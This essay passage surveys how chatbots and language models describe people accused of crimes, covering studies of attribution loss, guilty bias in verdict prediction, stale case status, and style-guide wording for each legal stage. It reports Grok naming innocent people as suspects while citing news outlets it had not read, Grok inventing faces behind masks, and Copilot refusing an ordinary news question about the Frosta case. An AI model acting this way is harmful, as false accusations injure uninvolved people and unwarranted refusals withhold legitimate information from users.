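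The models rarely made up names or numbers. More often they presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as undisputed fact about TikTok's dangers, or wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying who saw it that way. A chatbot that writes only that Daniel Marsh "is accused of" arson also omits the source, so the reader cannot tell whether the accuser is a prosecutor or a neighbour. One researcher coded all forty answers, which covered a single topic, and Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional. The sample shows that the error happens but is too small to establish how often.

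Informal expressions of doubt may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, a 2026 experiment on Japanese medical videos, found that summarising the transcripts mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. If the same happens with crime stories, summaries would tend to keep the "alleged" in a police statement but turn a neighbour's "I think it was him, but don't quote me" into a flat assertion. Losing the neighbour's hedge would be worse than losing "alleged", because the neighbour's claim is weaker.

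Journalists who graded chatbots' answers about the news found a much lower rate of this error. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, organised the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found a significant failure to separate opinion from fact in 6% of them. Individual broadcasters reported rates from 1% to 17%.

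The 6% and 44.9% figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because the journalists counted only problems they considered significant, and many of their questions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, involved few contested claims. In one of the mistakes they recorded, Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. An answer that presented the police account of a fire as fact would make the same mistake.

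### Errors in the accused person's favour

Models can also make someone's part in a crime look smaller than the source does. Park and colleagues use the term "accountability distortion" for a vanishing actor, causal fading or role reversal, because each alters who did what to whom. Among the detected distortions that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction, 548 (67.4%) made him look less responsible and 265 made him look more responsible. Stories narrated by neutral observers were the most lenient, with 35 detections in the perpetrator's favour and 2 against. Only stories narrated by bereaved relatives leaned clearly the other way. The count excludes attribution loss, so the same story can also repeat a police theory as fact while blurring who committed the crime.

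One of their examples comes from an article about an arrest in Cagliari, Sardinia. According to the article, a man persuaded his former partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her. In the model's story, a conversation between them "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". Both judges objected that the story no longer identified who acted. An automatic search for hedging words would have accepted the story because it still contains "alleged". But the woman had accused a particular man of raping her, and the story presented this as something that grew out of a conversation. The change did not better protect the presumption of innocence, because "allegedly" already left his guilt open.

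The police had only arrested this man. The researchers' scheme has one category for perpetrators and none for people who are only accused, so the 67.4% does not measure how often models softened the conduct of convicted people.

Pairs of judges disagreed 65.9% of the time when an accountability judgement implicated the perpetrator, and 2.7% of the time otherwise. This gap probably overstates how much harder such cases are, because the judges recorded whom a distortion concerned only when they had found one. The 2.7% group therefore presumably includes the many outputs in which both judges found nothing and so agreed. Even so, disagreement in about two-thirds of the cases that matter most is a serious weakness in the measurement.

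The three researchers did little better than the judges at agreeing on labels. They independently relabelled 50 outputs on which the judges had split, and were unanimous on 15. In 18 of the 50, the judges had agreed that something had changed but disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint excused it. One researcher excused the change in 15 of these outputs, while another rejected it in 12.

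It is safer to count only the distortions that both judges found. On that count, 6.4% of stories and 0.4% of summaries contained an unexcused accountability distortion. Neither judge found a role reversal in any summary. This suggests that role errors like those that harmed Brian Hood and Martin Bernklau come mainly from what a model recalls or how it combines pages, and much less from summarising one complete article.

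Checking facts one at a time does not reliably catch when a story leaves out who did something. In an audit of 1,445 stories, excluding routine news such as trade and sport, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article. At least one judge found an accountability distortion in 34% of those 562, although both judges agreed on only 27 stories.

Over-hedging is a more obvious way to favour the offender. In the BBC's first round of research, published in February 2025, someone asked Gemini whether Lucy Letby, a British neonatal nurse, was innocent. Nieman Lab reported that Gemini's answer left this for each individual to decide and omitted her convictions for murder and attempted murder. Some people dispute those verdicts, and an answer may report their reasons, but a user who never learns of the convictions cannot understand the dispute.

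Users can learn even less when a model refuses to answer. In the later study, Norway's public broadcaster asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which a small-town doctor was at the time accused of abusing patients. Copilot replied that the topic was off limits. The evaluators suspected that the subject of abuse had triggered a safety filter, which kept users from learning about one of the country's biggest news stories. Such refusals were rare, occurring on 17 of 3,113 questions.

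### Answers that mix old and new reports

Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems in the EBU study. Several weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. A model could make the same mistake about Marsh by reporting his acquittal in one sentence and describing him as awaiting trial in the next.

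Finnish evaluators observed that chatbots often combine articles published at different times into a misleading narrative. The BBC found an example in ChatGPT's answer about Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison before an appeal court quashed his murder conviction. The answer stated that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited reported that the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The evaluator called this materially unfair to the police, whom the answer portrayed as waiting for the court before looking for anyone else.

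In another error, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A model using the same reasoning would conclude that someone had been acquitted because it found no reports of a conviction.

The journalists found significant problems in 45% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, including words attributed to the wrong person. This is perhaps the study's closest figure to an error rate for named people. One shared question, "What did Marine Le Pen do?", concerned a French politician recently convicted of embezzlement, but the grading categories do not separate errors about the stage of a case from other inaccuracies.

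These percentages should be read with some caution. The graders worked for broadcasters with a stake in the outcome, since chatbots use their reporting and may draw away their audiences. They also asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have encouraged some false citations. But they did not choose questions to cause errors, and they chose them too far ahead to include many fast-moving stories, where errors are more likely. Early reports of an arrest are often fast-moving stories.

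The chatbots improved between the two rounds. Among answers graded by the BBC alone, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. The two samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers. The EBU (2025) wrote in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No later round seems to have appeared, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an article about an event held in July, still relied on the 2025 figures. The chatbots' developers have released several newer models since the tests.

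### Models that decide guilt

In research on verdict prediction, a model reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts what the court decided. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) argues that such models lean towards conviction because of their training data. Most of the cases in it end in a guilty verdict, and the written facts usually follow the prosecution's account, even when the defendant was acquitted.

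The main measure is the False Guilty Rate, the share of acquitted defendants whom a model predicts to be guilty. On a collection of 3,412 real South Korean judgments, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to predict verdicts had a rate of 82.93%. With a structured prompt, GPT-4.1 mini had a rate of 59.71% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76.75%.

Jeong and Lee tried to correct this by giving the model a second role as a defence lawyer. In that role, it looks for reasonable doubt about whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for his actions. With Qwen 2.5, a small open model, the False Guilty Rate fell from 84.49% to 16.69%, but the share of guilty defendants it acquitted rose from about 10% to 31%. The False Guilty Rate barely changed for GPT-4.1 mini, at 58.46%, and rose from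 36.73% to 46.39% for Llama 3.1.

The bias also depends on the prompt. A separate test used artificially constructed acquittals. When asked simply for a verdict, Qwen 2.5 convicted 29.64% of the innocent defendants and the same share of the guilty ones, so its verdicts carried no information about guilt. With a more structured prompt, it convicted nearly all the guilty defendants and more than half of the innocent ones. A False Guilty Rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions rather than the model's fixed attitude towards accused people.

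Judging a case is also a different task from describing a person. A verdict predictor has to choose between guilty and not guilty, but a chatbot asked about Marsh can report the charge and add that no court has ruled on it. A model that convicts too readily might still do this well, and one that predicts verdicts accurately might leave out every "prosecutors say". The defence lawyer would even be harmful in a chatbot that described convicted people, because looking for doubt in a proven case makes the chatbot hedge too much.

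Police statements and charge sheets often present the prosecution's version of events as if it had happened. A model that takes such a document at face value when predicting a verdict could plausibly do the same when a user asks for a summary of it.

*PROSE* (2026), another study of guilty bias, comes closer to testing the presumption of innocence. In one condition, the model reads only one sentence, which says that the defendant is accused of being involved in a named offence. The sentence gives no facts about what anyone did, so a model that convicts has only the accusation to rely on. The correct response is that the material does not establish guilt.

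A model's output can also depend on who the defendant is. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was open to the public. They tested the sentencing decisions of 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions and found bias throughout, strongest for demographic details. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly fairer. The experiment measured months in prison, and a model that sentences people unequally need not describe them unequally. But the results are a good reason to check whether a model's wording changes with the suspect's name or background.

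### Invented accusations and the missing test

The closest thing to a direct test of invented accusations is a safety check on Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Switzerland, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The testers used a two-step prompt that assumed a lawsuit that never happened. They also looked for answers that identified a real private person but got the biography wrong. The models almost always rejected the made-up lawsuit, except in the one tested language with little training text. They refused most requests for biographies, and their remaining answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. The testers decided the results did not justify blocking the release.

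They reported these results without error rates and noted that the answers varied a great deal between languages and names. The lawsuit prompt is also narrower than the cases that reached the courts, because it tests only whether a model accepts a user's false premise. ChatGPT made up the accusation against Mark Walters without being given one. The weak result in one language is still worrying, because a person falsely accused in a small language community may have few accurate pages online that contradict the error.

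Other benchmarks involve accusations but don't measure how models describe the accused. *SafePyramid* (2026), for instance, tests whether safety filters apply a written policy, and its scenarios include a user who wants to write an exposé of a local business owner based on anonymous tips. A filter can handle that request correctly even if the underlying model calls people guilty when they have only been charged.

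No published study seems to test directly how models describe people who are charged, acquitted or only the subject of rumour. The South Korean judgments include acquitted people, but only as cases for a model to decide, and ReTold-2k does not separate suspects from convicted offenders. There also seems to be no reliable figure for how often chatbots make false criminal allegations about named people in ordinary use. A developer who wants to know how often its own model reports a charge as a conviction would have to test this itself.

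## Establishing who the person is and where the case stands

Before a model describes Daniel Marsh to anyone, it has to settle which Daniel Marsh the user means and what has happened in his case. Five checks cover this, in the following order:

1. Confirm that the sources concern the same person.
2. Find the latest legal stage.
3. Date it.
4. Look specifically for a later acquittal, dropped charge or appeal.
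5. Tell the user what remains unconfirmed.

A model should first establish who the person is, because the other checks are useless if they concern someone else. For example, attributing a conviction to the wrong person is a false accusation even if the date is correct.

### What goes wrong without each check

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes two difficulties in working out whom a text is about. Several people can share a name, which can lead a model to confuse them. One person can also appear under several names. If the local paper reported the arrest of "Danny Marsh" and the verdict on "Daniel J. Marsh", for example, a model could miss Marsh's acquittal.

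Shared names are common even among the famous. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia and found that each matched 4.6 entries on average. Most people have no Wikipedia entry, so the number of namesakes is usually higher. In *AmbigDocs* (2024), Lee, Ye and Choi gave models sets of documents about different people or things with the same name. The leading models of the time often merged the facts or left it unclear which one the answer described. Newer models may do better, but the false AI Overview that led to the cancellation of Ashley MacIsaac's concert dates from December 2025.

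An answer that merges different people usually reads smoothly, and the only sign of the error may be a detail that does not fit, such as a job in a town where Marsh never lived. Before connecting anyone to a criminal case, the model should at least match the name and two other details, such as age and home town. If the details do not match, the model can ask which person the user means.

A model can't establish the latest stage of a case by going with what most pages report, because arrest stories often outnumber later ones. Most search results may still describe Marsh as "arrested" long after a jury has tried him. A case can also return to an earlier stage, as when an appeal court overturns a conviction and orders a retrial. Nor does a dropped charge always end a case, since prosecutors may have replaced it with a more serious one. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity's *How the Houston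 Chronicle's Coverage of Bond Misinforms the Public* (2022) describes a man whom prosecutors charged with aggravated assault in June 2017. They refiled the case as murder in April 2018, dismissed the assault charge that August, and dismissed the murder charge a year later. A model that found only the first dismissal would have reported that he was cleared while he still faced a murder charge.

An undated description of a legal stage implies that the case is still at that stage. "Marsh is awaiting trial" may rest on an article from two years ago, and the user can't tell. A present-tense verb or the word "currently" with no date nearby is a sign of this problem. "Prosecutors charged Marsh in March 2025" stays true whatever happened next. The date should be the event's rather than the web page's, since a website may update an old page for unrelated reasons.

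The model has to search separately for a later outcome, because a search for a name and a crime tends to return reports of the arrest. It is more likely to find the outcome if it adds the name of the court and words such as "acquitted", "discontinued", "dismissed" or "quashed". If it skips this step, its answer may leave out how the case ended, even if every sentence is accurate. If the search finds nothing, the model should not infer that the case is still open or that it ended in a conviction.

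The answer should then state any remaining gap, such as "I found a report of the charge from March 2025 but nothing about how the case ended." Otherwise, the user can't tell that the search was incomplete and won't know what to look for next.

These checks take time, and not every request needs all of them. Someone who pastes in an article and asks for a summary mainly wants to know what the article reports. The model can include the article's date in the summary and suggest checking for later developments if the user seems likely to act on the information.

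### How far to trust each source

| Source | What it is best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court records | What a court decided, and when | Results can appear late, and one case may span several files. |
| Official statements | Whom police have arrested, and whether they have released a name | Police and prosecutors present one side. |
| Established news reports | Who the person is, and what each side claims | Coverage often stops soon after the arrest. |
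| Social media posts | What people are claiming | Anyone can post, including impostors. |

This ranking applies to the legal stage. For identity, a news report that gives a man's age, street and occupation can be more useful than a court listing that gives only his name.

Court data can also be incomplete. The Ministry of Justice cautions in *Courts data* (2026) that its counts of completed cases in England and Wales may change because some results reach the system late. Court files also include the prosecution's opinions, sometimes even in a dismissal. In another of the Houston cases, the dismissal orders included the prosecutors' view that probable cause existed but that the case could not be proven beyond reasonable doubt. A model should report that the case was dismissed and should not present the prosecutors' remaining suspicion as a finding.

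Readers also get police statements through the news. *Source Variety, Event Frequency, and Context in Newspaper Crime Reporting* (Dailey and Wenger, 2016) examined a month of crime stories in six American newspapers and found that law enforcement was the most commonly cited source and often the only one. Five articles about Marsh's arrest may therefore all repeat one police press release, in which case a model should count them as one source rather than five.

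News organisations also report the start of cases more than the end. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity, which campaigns for changes to the criminal justice system, examined 219 Houston Chronicle articles about people accused of new crimes while out on bond. It found that 196 (89%) focused on the allegations and not the outcome. Of the 270 charges the articles covered, 83 had been dismissed by the time of the analysis, 49 had ended in a guilty plea or verdict, 10 had ended in probation without a conviction, and 120 were unresolved. The newspaper's last article about the man later charged with murder appeared a week after the first charge, so it never reported the murder charge or its dismissal.

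The 89% figure probably overstates the general imbalance, because the group selected stories about rearrests, which naturally concentrate on the new allegation. The study also compares allegations with outcomes of every kind, so it cannot establish that acquittals get less coverage than convictions. But journalists also describe covering allegations more than outcomes. In *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories*, Daniszewski acknowledged in 2021 that the Associated Press usually did not follow up its brief reports of minor arrests, so it might not know whether prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the suspect. For a minor case, a model may therefore find several copies of the arrest story and no report of the outcome.

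### How quickly "awaiting trial" goes out of date

Court statistics give a rough idea of how long a description of a case stays correct. The Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases in England and Wales, completed 27,837 cases in the three months to 30 June 2026 and had 80,829 open at the end, according to the Ministry of Justice. Completions each month therefore equalled about 11.5% of the open caseload. If every open case had the same chance of finishing in any month, about 23% would still be open after 12 months (0.885^12). In the magistrates' courts, which handle less serious offences, monthly completions equalled about 31% of the open caseload.

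| Time since the case began | Still open, Crown Court | Still open, magistrates' courts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% | 32% |
| 6 months | 48% | 11% |
| 12 months | 23% | 1% |
| 24 months | 5% | Under 0.1% |

Assuming a constant rate is crude, but it fits the official figures fairly well. It implies that half of Crown Court cases finish within about 173 days, and the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) gives a median of 181 days from charge to completion for late 2025.

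The average combines defendants who plead guilty, many of whose cases end early, with those who do not, whose cases take much longer. Among defendants who pleaded not guilty and went before a jury, half waited more than 48.9 weeks from the case's arrival at the Crown Court to the first main hearing. If Marsh denies the arson, a year-old report that he is awaiting trial could easily still be right. The Crown Court totals also include appeals and cases sent there only for sentencing, so the table shows roughly how quickly information goes out of date but cannot predict where any one case stands.

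How finished cases ended matters just as much. The Crown Prosecution Service brings most prosecutions for serious crimes in England and Wales. Its *Casework statistics* for 2025–26 show that 77% of Crown Court defendants were convicted, 15.7% had their prosecutions dropped and 5.4% were acquitted. Of 100 people charged a year ago, about 23 would still be waiting. Applying those shares to the rest, about 59 would have been convicted, 12 would have had their prosecutions dropped and 4 would have been acquitted. In the remaining one or two cases, the defendant had, for instance, absconded or died.

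A model that described all 100 as awaiting trial would be wrong about 77 of them. It would leave out a conviction for 59, and for 16 it would present the accusation as unresolved when the case had ended in their favour. Guessing that all 100 had been convicted would be worse, because it would wrongly describe about 40 people as convicted. Dropped prosecutions outnumber acquittals by about three to one, so a model that searches only for the word "acquitted" will miss most of the people who left court without a conviction.

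These proportions do not apply to other countries. The Texas Center for Justice and Equity notes that in Harris County, which includes Houston, more than 57% of the criminal cases that courts closed in 2021 ended in dismissal. A model that assumed a charge there had led to a conviction would be wrong more often than right.

### Suspects in breaking news

In the first hours after a crime, thousands of people may already be posting guesses about who did it before there is a court record, a charge or an official name. Someone shot and killed the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. By late afternoon the next day, the authorities had nobody in custody and had not named a suspect, according to *Fact-checking false claims about shooter’s identity in Charlie Kirk shooting* (Abels, Tuquero and Briceño, 2025).

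CBS News found ten posts in which Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, misidentified the suspect before the authorities released a name. One of the men it named was Michael Mallinson, whom NDTV describes as a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto. Futurism, citing the New York Times, traces the claim to an account that impersonated a Fox television station in Reno and posted his name and photograph. A NewsGuard article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, reports that when users asked Grok whether the rumour was true, it replied that Mallinson was "the alleged suspect", "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News".

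Grok's answer named the wrong person, though the word "alleged" and a list of sources made it look careful. "Alleged" did not correct the error, because nobody with any authority had alleged anything against Mallinson. The list of sources made the error worse by attaching the names of real newsrooms to an impostor's post. A model should cite a news organisation for an accusation only if it has opened that organisation's article and found the accusation there.

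Google made a role error in the same case. On the evening after the shooting, an AI Overview described Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the person of interest the FBI was seeking. The error was gone by the next morning. Google told CBS News that the vast majority of such searches returned accurate answers and that its systems might have misread web content or missed context. That may be true, but accurate answers to other searches do little to help Kozak. The cause may have been the same as in the cases of Martin Bernklau and Brian Hood, whose names also appeared near descriptions of crimes.

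AI-altered images also caused confusion. Grok produced "enhanced" versions of photographs the FBI had released. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one, which briefly made an invented face look like evidence, and then noted that the image distorted the man's face and clothing. On 12 September, Utah's governor announced that the suspect in custody was Tyler Robinson, who was 22. One of the altered images had shown a much older man.

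Similar errors followed the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025. Social media users circulated a photograph of an innocent man who shared the name Naveed Akram with one of the alleged attackers. The AI Incident Database includes a report that CBS News repeated the false identification. No chatbot seems to have started the error, but a model that searched the news that day could have found the wrong man in an established outlet. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that Grok also wrongly described the man who had disarmed an attacker as an Israeli hostage, and cited CNN.

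In January 2026, an officer of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the videos, and X users asked Grok to remove it. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that Grok appeared to have generated the bare face that then circulated. A model cannot recover a face hidden by a mask, so it generates a plausible one. Rumours also spread that the officer was named Steve Grove. Brumfiel (2026) describes attacks on the Facebook page of one uninvolved Steve Grove and what appeared to be a disinformation campaign against another, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

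In June 2026, British police released footage of officers handcuffing Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, as he told them he had been stabbed. Nowak died, and a court has convicted another man of his murder. Hampshire police did not name the officers, but Grok misidentified them as two people who had not been there. One of the two, Christi Hill, told Full Fact in *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’* that people had called her a murderer and that police had to move her temporarily for her safety. Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online* explains that the photographs in online posts misidentifying the officers apparently came from old articles about bravery award nominations. Hill had left the force in April 2024, before Nowak died, so checking the dates might have prevented this error.

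### Memory, search and when to decline

A model without live search may deny that a recent attack happened or give a name that merely sounds plausible. Live search solves that problem but exposes the model to whatever people are posting, including deliberate fakes. Mallinson had no connection to the shooting, so Grok could have picked up the false claim about him only from new material.

A model may be able to rely on memory for a famous conviction from decades ago, although an appeal court could have overturned it since. It should search for the current status of any case that was open when its training data ended. If it has no search tool, it should give the last stage it knows of, with a date, and add that the case may have progressed since then.

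A model should decline to identify a suspect unless the authorities have identified one or an established news organisation has done so through its own reporting. It should also decline when it cannot tell two people with the same name apart, or when a user asks it to reveal a masked face. It can still discuss the event without supplying a name. On 11 September 2025, a good answer about Mallinson would have been that police had not released a name and that no reliable report supported the claim against him.

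Relying only on official announcements would give the authorities too much control, especially when the person works for them. In Minneapolis, the Star Tribune, NPR and others established the ICE officer's real name. A model can use such reporting if the outlet explains how it identified the person. It should not rely on an article that only repeats what is circulating online, as the photograph of the wrong Naveed Akram shows.

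Waiting can put people at risk if they need a description of someone dangerous nearby, but a model can pass on an official appeal without guessing at a name. In Kirk's case, the authorities named a suspect less than two days after the shooting. A chatbot that waited for them would not have withheld any reliable identification, and it would not have added to the accusations against Mallinson.

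## Choosing the words for each legal stage

Even if a model knows that police have arrested Daniel Marsh and prosecutors have not yet charged him, it can still mislead the user with one preposition. "Police arrested Marsh for setting fire to a house" implies that he set the fire, while "police arrested Marsh on suspicion of arson" reports only what the police think. Newsrooms have argued about choices like this for decades, and their style guides are a good starting point for a chatbot.

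American newsrooms usually follow the Associated Press Stylebook, whose 58th edition came out in May 2026. ACES's *AP announces stylebook changes; "healthcare" tops list* (2026), an article from a society of editors, mentions no change to "alleged" or "arrest". It reports a new entry on "accident", which recommends words such as "crash" where possible "to avoid the implication of blamelessness where negligence may be involved". A word that sounds neutral, as "accident" does, can therefore favour the person responsible. AP sells the Stylebook, but copies of its crime entries circulate online. One, Douban's *AP Style*, is undated and includes a Missouri newsroom's local rules, though its entry on arrests agrees with the summary in Writing Explained's *AP Style Arrest*.

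Other guides set principles and leave the vocabulary to the writer. Reuters' *Standards & Values* states that charges "should not be conveyed as a sign of guilt" and requires reporters to let the accused give their side. *Guidance on court reporting* (2025), from Britain's main press regulator, IPSO, asks for reports of legal proceedings to be fair and accurate. Section 13 of the *Pressekodex* (2025), the German Press Council's code, applies the presumption of innocence to the press itself, and the Council rules on complaints that a publication has broken it.

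Guidance written to protect suspects covers images as well as words. Fair Trials wants a ban on press photographs of people in restraints, and cites research linking the use of cages and glass boxes in court to more convictions. AP doesn't ban even mugshots, but it advises keeping them out of the lead position until there is a conviction, according to Gateway Journalism Review (2024). A chatbot that writes only text can create the same picture by mentioning that officers led Marsh away in handcuffs. People are usually handcuffed when they are arrested, so this detail doesn't indicate whether he set the fire.

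### What "alleged" does and does not do

Many of the guides advise against relying on the word "alleged". Columbia Journalism Review reports the view that calling someone an "alleged thief" protects a writer against libel no better than calling him a "cute" one. *Legal language*, a guide from the City University of New York's journalism school, notes that, grammatically, a writer who puts "alleged" in front of "murderer" is still calling the person a murderer. Patch, a network of local news sites, warns its reporters that "allegedly" is a "security blanket" that gives them no legal protection.

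FindLaw, a legal information site, explains that news outlets use "allegedly" to avoid lawsuits, but the word may not protect them. In common-law countries, someone who repeats a defamatory accusation is generally liable as if they had made it, and a sentence with "allegedly" in it still repeats the accusation. Reporters get more protection from privilege, a defence that covers fair and accurate reports of court hearings and many official statements. Unlike "Marsh is an alleged arsonist", the sentence "Prosecutors charged Marsh with arson on 12 March" describes an official act that a reader can check.

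The word also leaves out who is making the accusation, which could be a prosecutor or a stranger on Facebook. AP therefore tells writers to name the source of an allegation, which in a criminal case should be an arrest record, an indictment or a public official connected with the case. AP also objects to redundant uses, as in "the district attorney accused her of allegedly taking a bribe", where "accused" already makes clear that the bribe is an allegation.

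The guides disagree about whether writers should use "alleged" at all. UEN's *3 Common Mistakes*, part of a journalism textbook, advises writers to avoid it altogether. AP allows it for an unproved act, as in "alleged bribe", provided the story names the accuser somewhere. AP's position is more practical for a chatbot, which often has no other short way to refer to a disputed event after the first mention.

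Even then, "alleged" or "allegedly" has to go next to the part that is in dispute. AP contrasts "he attended the alleged meeting", which casts doubt on whether there was a meeting, with "he allegedly attended the meeting", which casts doubt only on whether he was there. In Marsh's case, nobody doubts that the house burned down, so "the alleged fire" is absurd, but "the alleged arson" makes sense if the cause might have been faulty wiring. If investigators have shown that someone started the fire deliberately, only Marsh's part in it should be called alleged.

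After the mass shooting in Arizona in January 2011, a caption in The Independent referred to "six people allegedly shot dead by Jared Loughner". *Errors & Omissions*, the newspaper's column on its own mistakes, criticised "allegedly" as absurdly cautious, because Loughner had been caught in the act and the paper had already reported as fact that he fired the shots.

In such cases, a guideline under section 13 of the German press rules lets journalists call someone the perpetrator before a verdict if he committed the act in full public view, or if he has confessed and there is other evidence against him. The AP entries contain no such exception. Giving it to a chatbot would be risky, since the people who spread Michael Mallinson's name after Charlie Kirk's murder also seemed sure they knew who had done it. A narrower rule would be safer. When the authorities and established reporters agree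 about what someone did in front of witnesses, the model can state the act ("he shot six people") and leave the name of the offence to the court. Whether a killing is murder usually depends on what the killer intended, and sometimes on whether he was sane, and bystanders can't see either.

### When naming the source is not enough

"Police said" is nearly always better than "allegedly", and models often drop such attributions when they summarise. But a correctly attributed claim can still mislead. After George Floyd's death in 2020, the Minneapolis police said in a statement that he had appeared to be in medical distress. As Gateway Journalism Review recounts, the statement left out that an officer, Derek Chauvin, had knelt on Floyd's neck for about nine and a half minutes. A chatbot that repeated the statement with "police said" in front would have followed most style guides and still given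 its user a badly distorted account of the death.

AP added a criminal justice chapter to its Stylebook in 2024, warning that police accounts in the first hours are "very incomplete and can be inaccurate". AP tells reporters to ask the police how they know something, and to write in the story which details they could not confirm. Patch, by contrast, generally lets its reporters attribute anything in a police report to the police. A chatbot can't question the police, but it can include the accused person's denial and any known fact in their favour, which German press law also expects of journalists. It can also mention when the only account comes from the police.

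The choice of verb also matters. Reuters discourages "insists", because it can suggest that the reporter has taken a side, and "refute", because it means to disprove. "Failed to comment" makes silence sound like a lapse. AP has similar doubts about "admit", which may imply wrongdoing where there was none. If a model writes that a witness "explained" what she saw while Marsh "claimed" he was at work, the verbs imply that she is more believable than he is, so "said" is better for both.

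### Arrests, suspects and labels

The guides agree most closely on avoiding "arrested for". AP replaces it with "arrested on a charge of" or, if nobody has filed a charge, "arrested on suspicion of". NPR guidance published by Texas Public Radio (2018) similarly advises against "charged for" because it ties the person to the crime more closely than "charged with". In England, police usually arrest people before they are charged, so a model should use "on suspicion of" unless it has found a charge.

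A report of an arrest can be useful without naming the person. The College of Policing's *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes* lets forces in England and Wales release an arrested person's age, gender and home town, along with the nature, date and general location of the alleged offence. "Police arrested a 34-year-old man from the town on suspicion of arson" gives neighbours most of the information they need.

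"Indicted" needs a short explanation because, as The Dish's *A Linguistic Perp Walk* (2014) points out, it sounds like a court's judgment but means only "formally accused". In New York, a bare majority of a grand jury can indict someone on "reasonable cause to believe" that he committed a crime, while a conviction requires a unanimous jury and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A model writing for people outside the United States could write that a grand jury formally accused the person.

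Reporters often misuse "suspect" for an offender nobody has identified, as in "the suspect ran from the house as it caught fire". The UEN textbook explains the danger as a syllogism: if the suspect did it, and the police later name Marsh as the suspect, then Marsh did it. Before the police have anyone in mind, the accurate phrase is "the arsonist", or "whoever started the fire" if it might have been an accident. "Person of interest" is vaguer than "suspect". CUNY's guide notes that such a person may be wanted only for questioning, perhaps as a witness, so a model should not replace the phrase with "suspect".

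Labels cause the most disagreement. AP rules out "accused slayer", "alleged killer" and "suspected shooter", and instead uses the person's name followed by the accusation, as in "Ralph Hornsby, charged with killing the man". The Dish accepts that headlines are too short for this, and prefers "murder suspect" to "alleged murderer" because it at least doesn't call the person a murderer. The Criminal Justice Alliance's *Writing Guide* would replace both "suspects" and "defendants" with "people awaiting trial". That is considerate towards defendants, but it misstates the legal stage of suspects who haven't been charged, since they may never be tried.

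AP also tells writers not to call a death a murder until a court has convicted someone of it. It prefers "charged with murder in the shooting of his girlfriend" to "charged with murdering his girlfriend", because the first version keeps the charge separate from the description of the death. Avoiding "murder" can seem cold to a bereaved family, but "killed" and "shot" don't soften what happened, and they remain accurate if the jury decides the killing was manslaughter or self-defence.

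Guides written for other good purposes can use words that don't fit the legal stage. Gloucester City Council's *Words Matter* (2025), which aims to keep victim-blaming out of public communications, advises writers to state what "the perpetrator" has been arrested on suspicion of. The word "perpetrator" treats the person as guilty when they are only suspected.

Careful wording is most likely to fail in short text, because there is so little room for it. The Deutscher Presserat (2023) found that a headline breached section 13 by presenting an alleged attack by a rapper as fact, although it was disputed whether the attack had happened and American prosecutors had not pursued the case. In another decision, described in *Video von Magdeburg verletzte Würde der Opfer*, the Presserat objected to prejudicial reports about a police officer that were based only on an initial suspicion. Chatbots write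 headings, bullet points and conversation titles, and users may read only those. The title "Daniel Marsh arson charge" avoids asserting guilt and is only slightly longer than "Arsonist Daniel Marsh".

### What to call the person who made the complaint

No term for a person who reports being the victim of a crime satisfies everyone. AP avoids "alleged victim" where possible because it is "too easily construed as skepticism of a victim's account". BuzzFeed News prefers "alleged victim" to "accuser", which it thinks blames the victim. Dr. Ink, a columnist for the journalism institute Poynter, explains that lawyers and journalists use "alleged" to reinforce the presumption of innocence. The British legal magazine Law Gazette uses "rape complainant" and finds it too mild for so serious a crime, but concludes that it is probably the best term available.

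The objections to calling someone a victim before the verdict are strongest when the trial is about whether a crime took place. If a man accused of rape says the woman consented, calling her "the victim" implies that he is guilty. If he says he was never there, it may not. Andrew Malkinson, whom the Law Gazette mentions, spent 17 years in prison for a rape another man had committed. The woman was a victim whoever the rapist was, so a writer could have called her one at every stage without implying anything about Malkinson. AP's test for "alleged" therefore settles much of this dispute too. "Victim" is fair unless somebody contests that the crime happened, in which case "complainant" is fairer.

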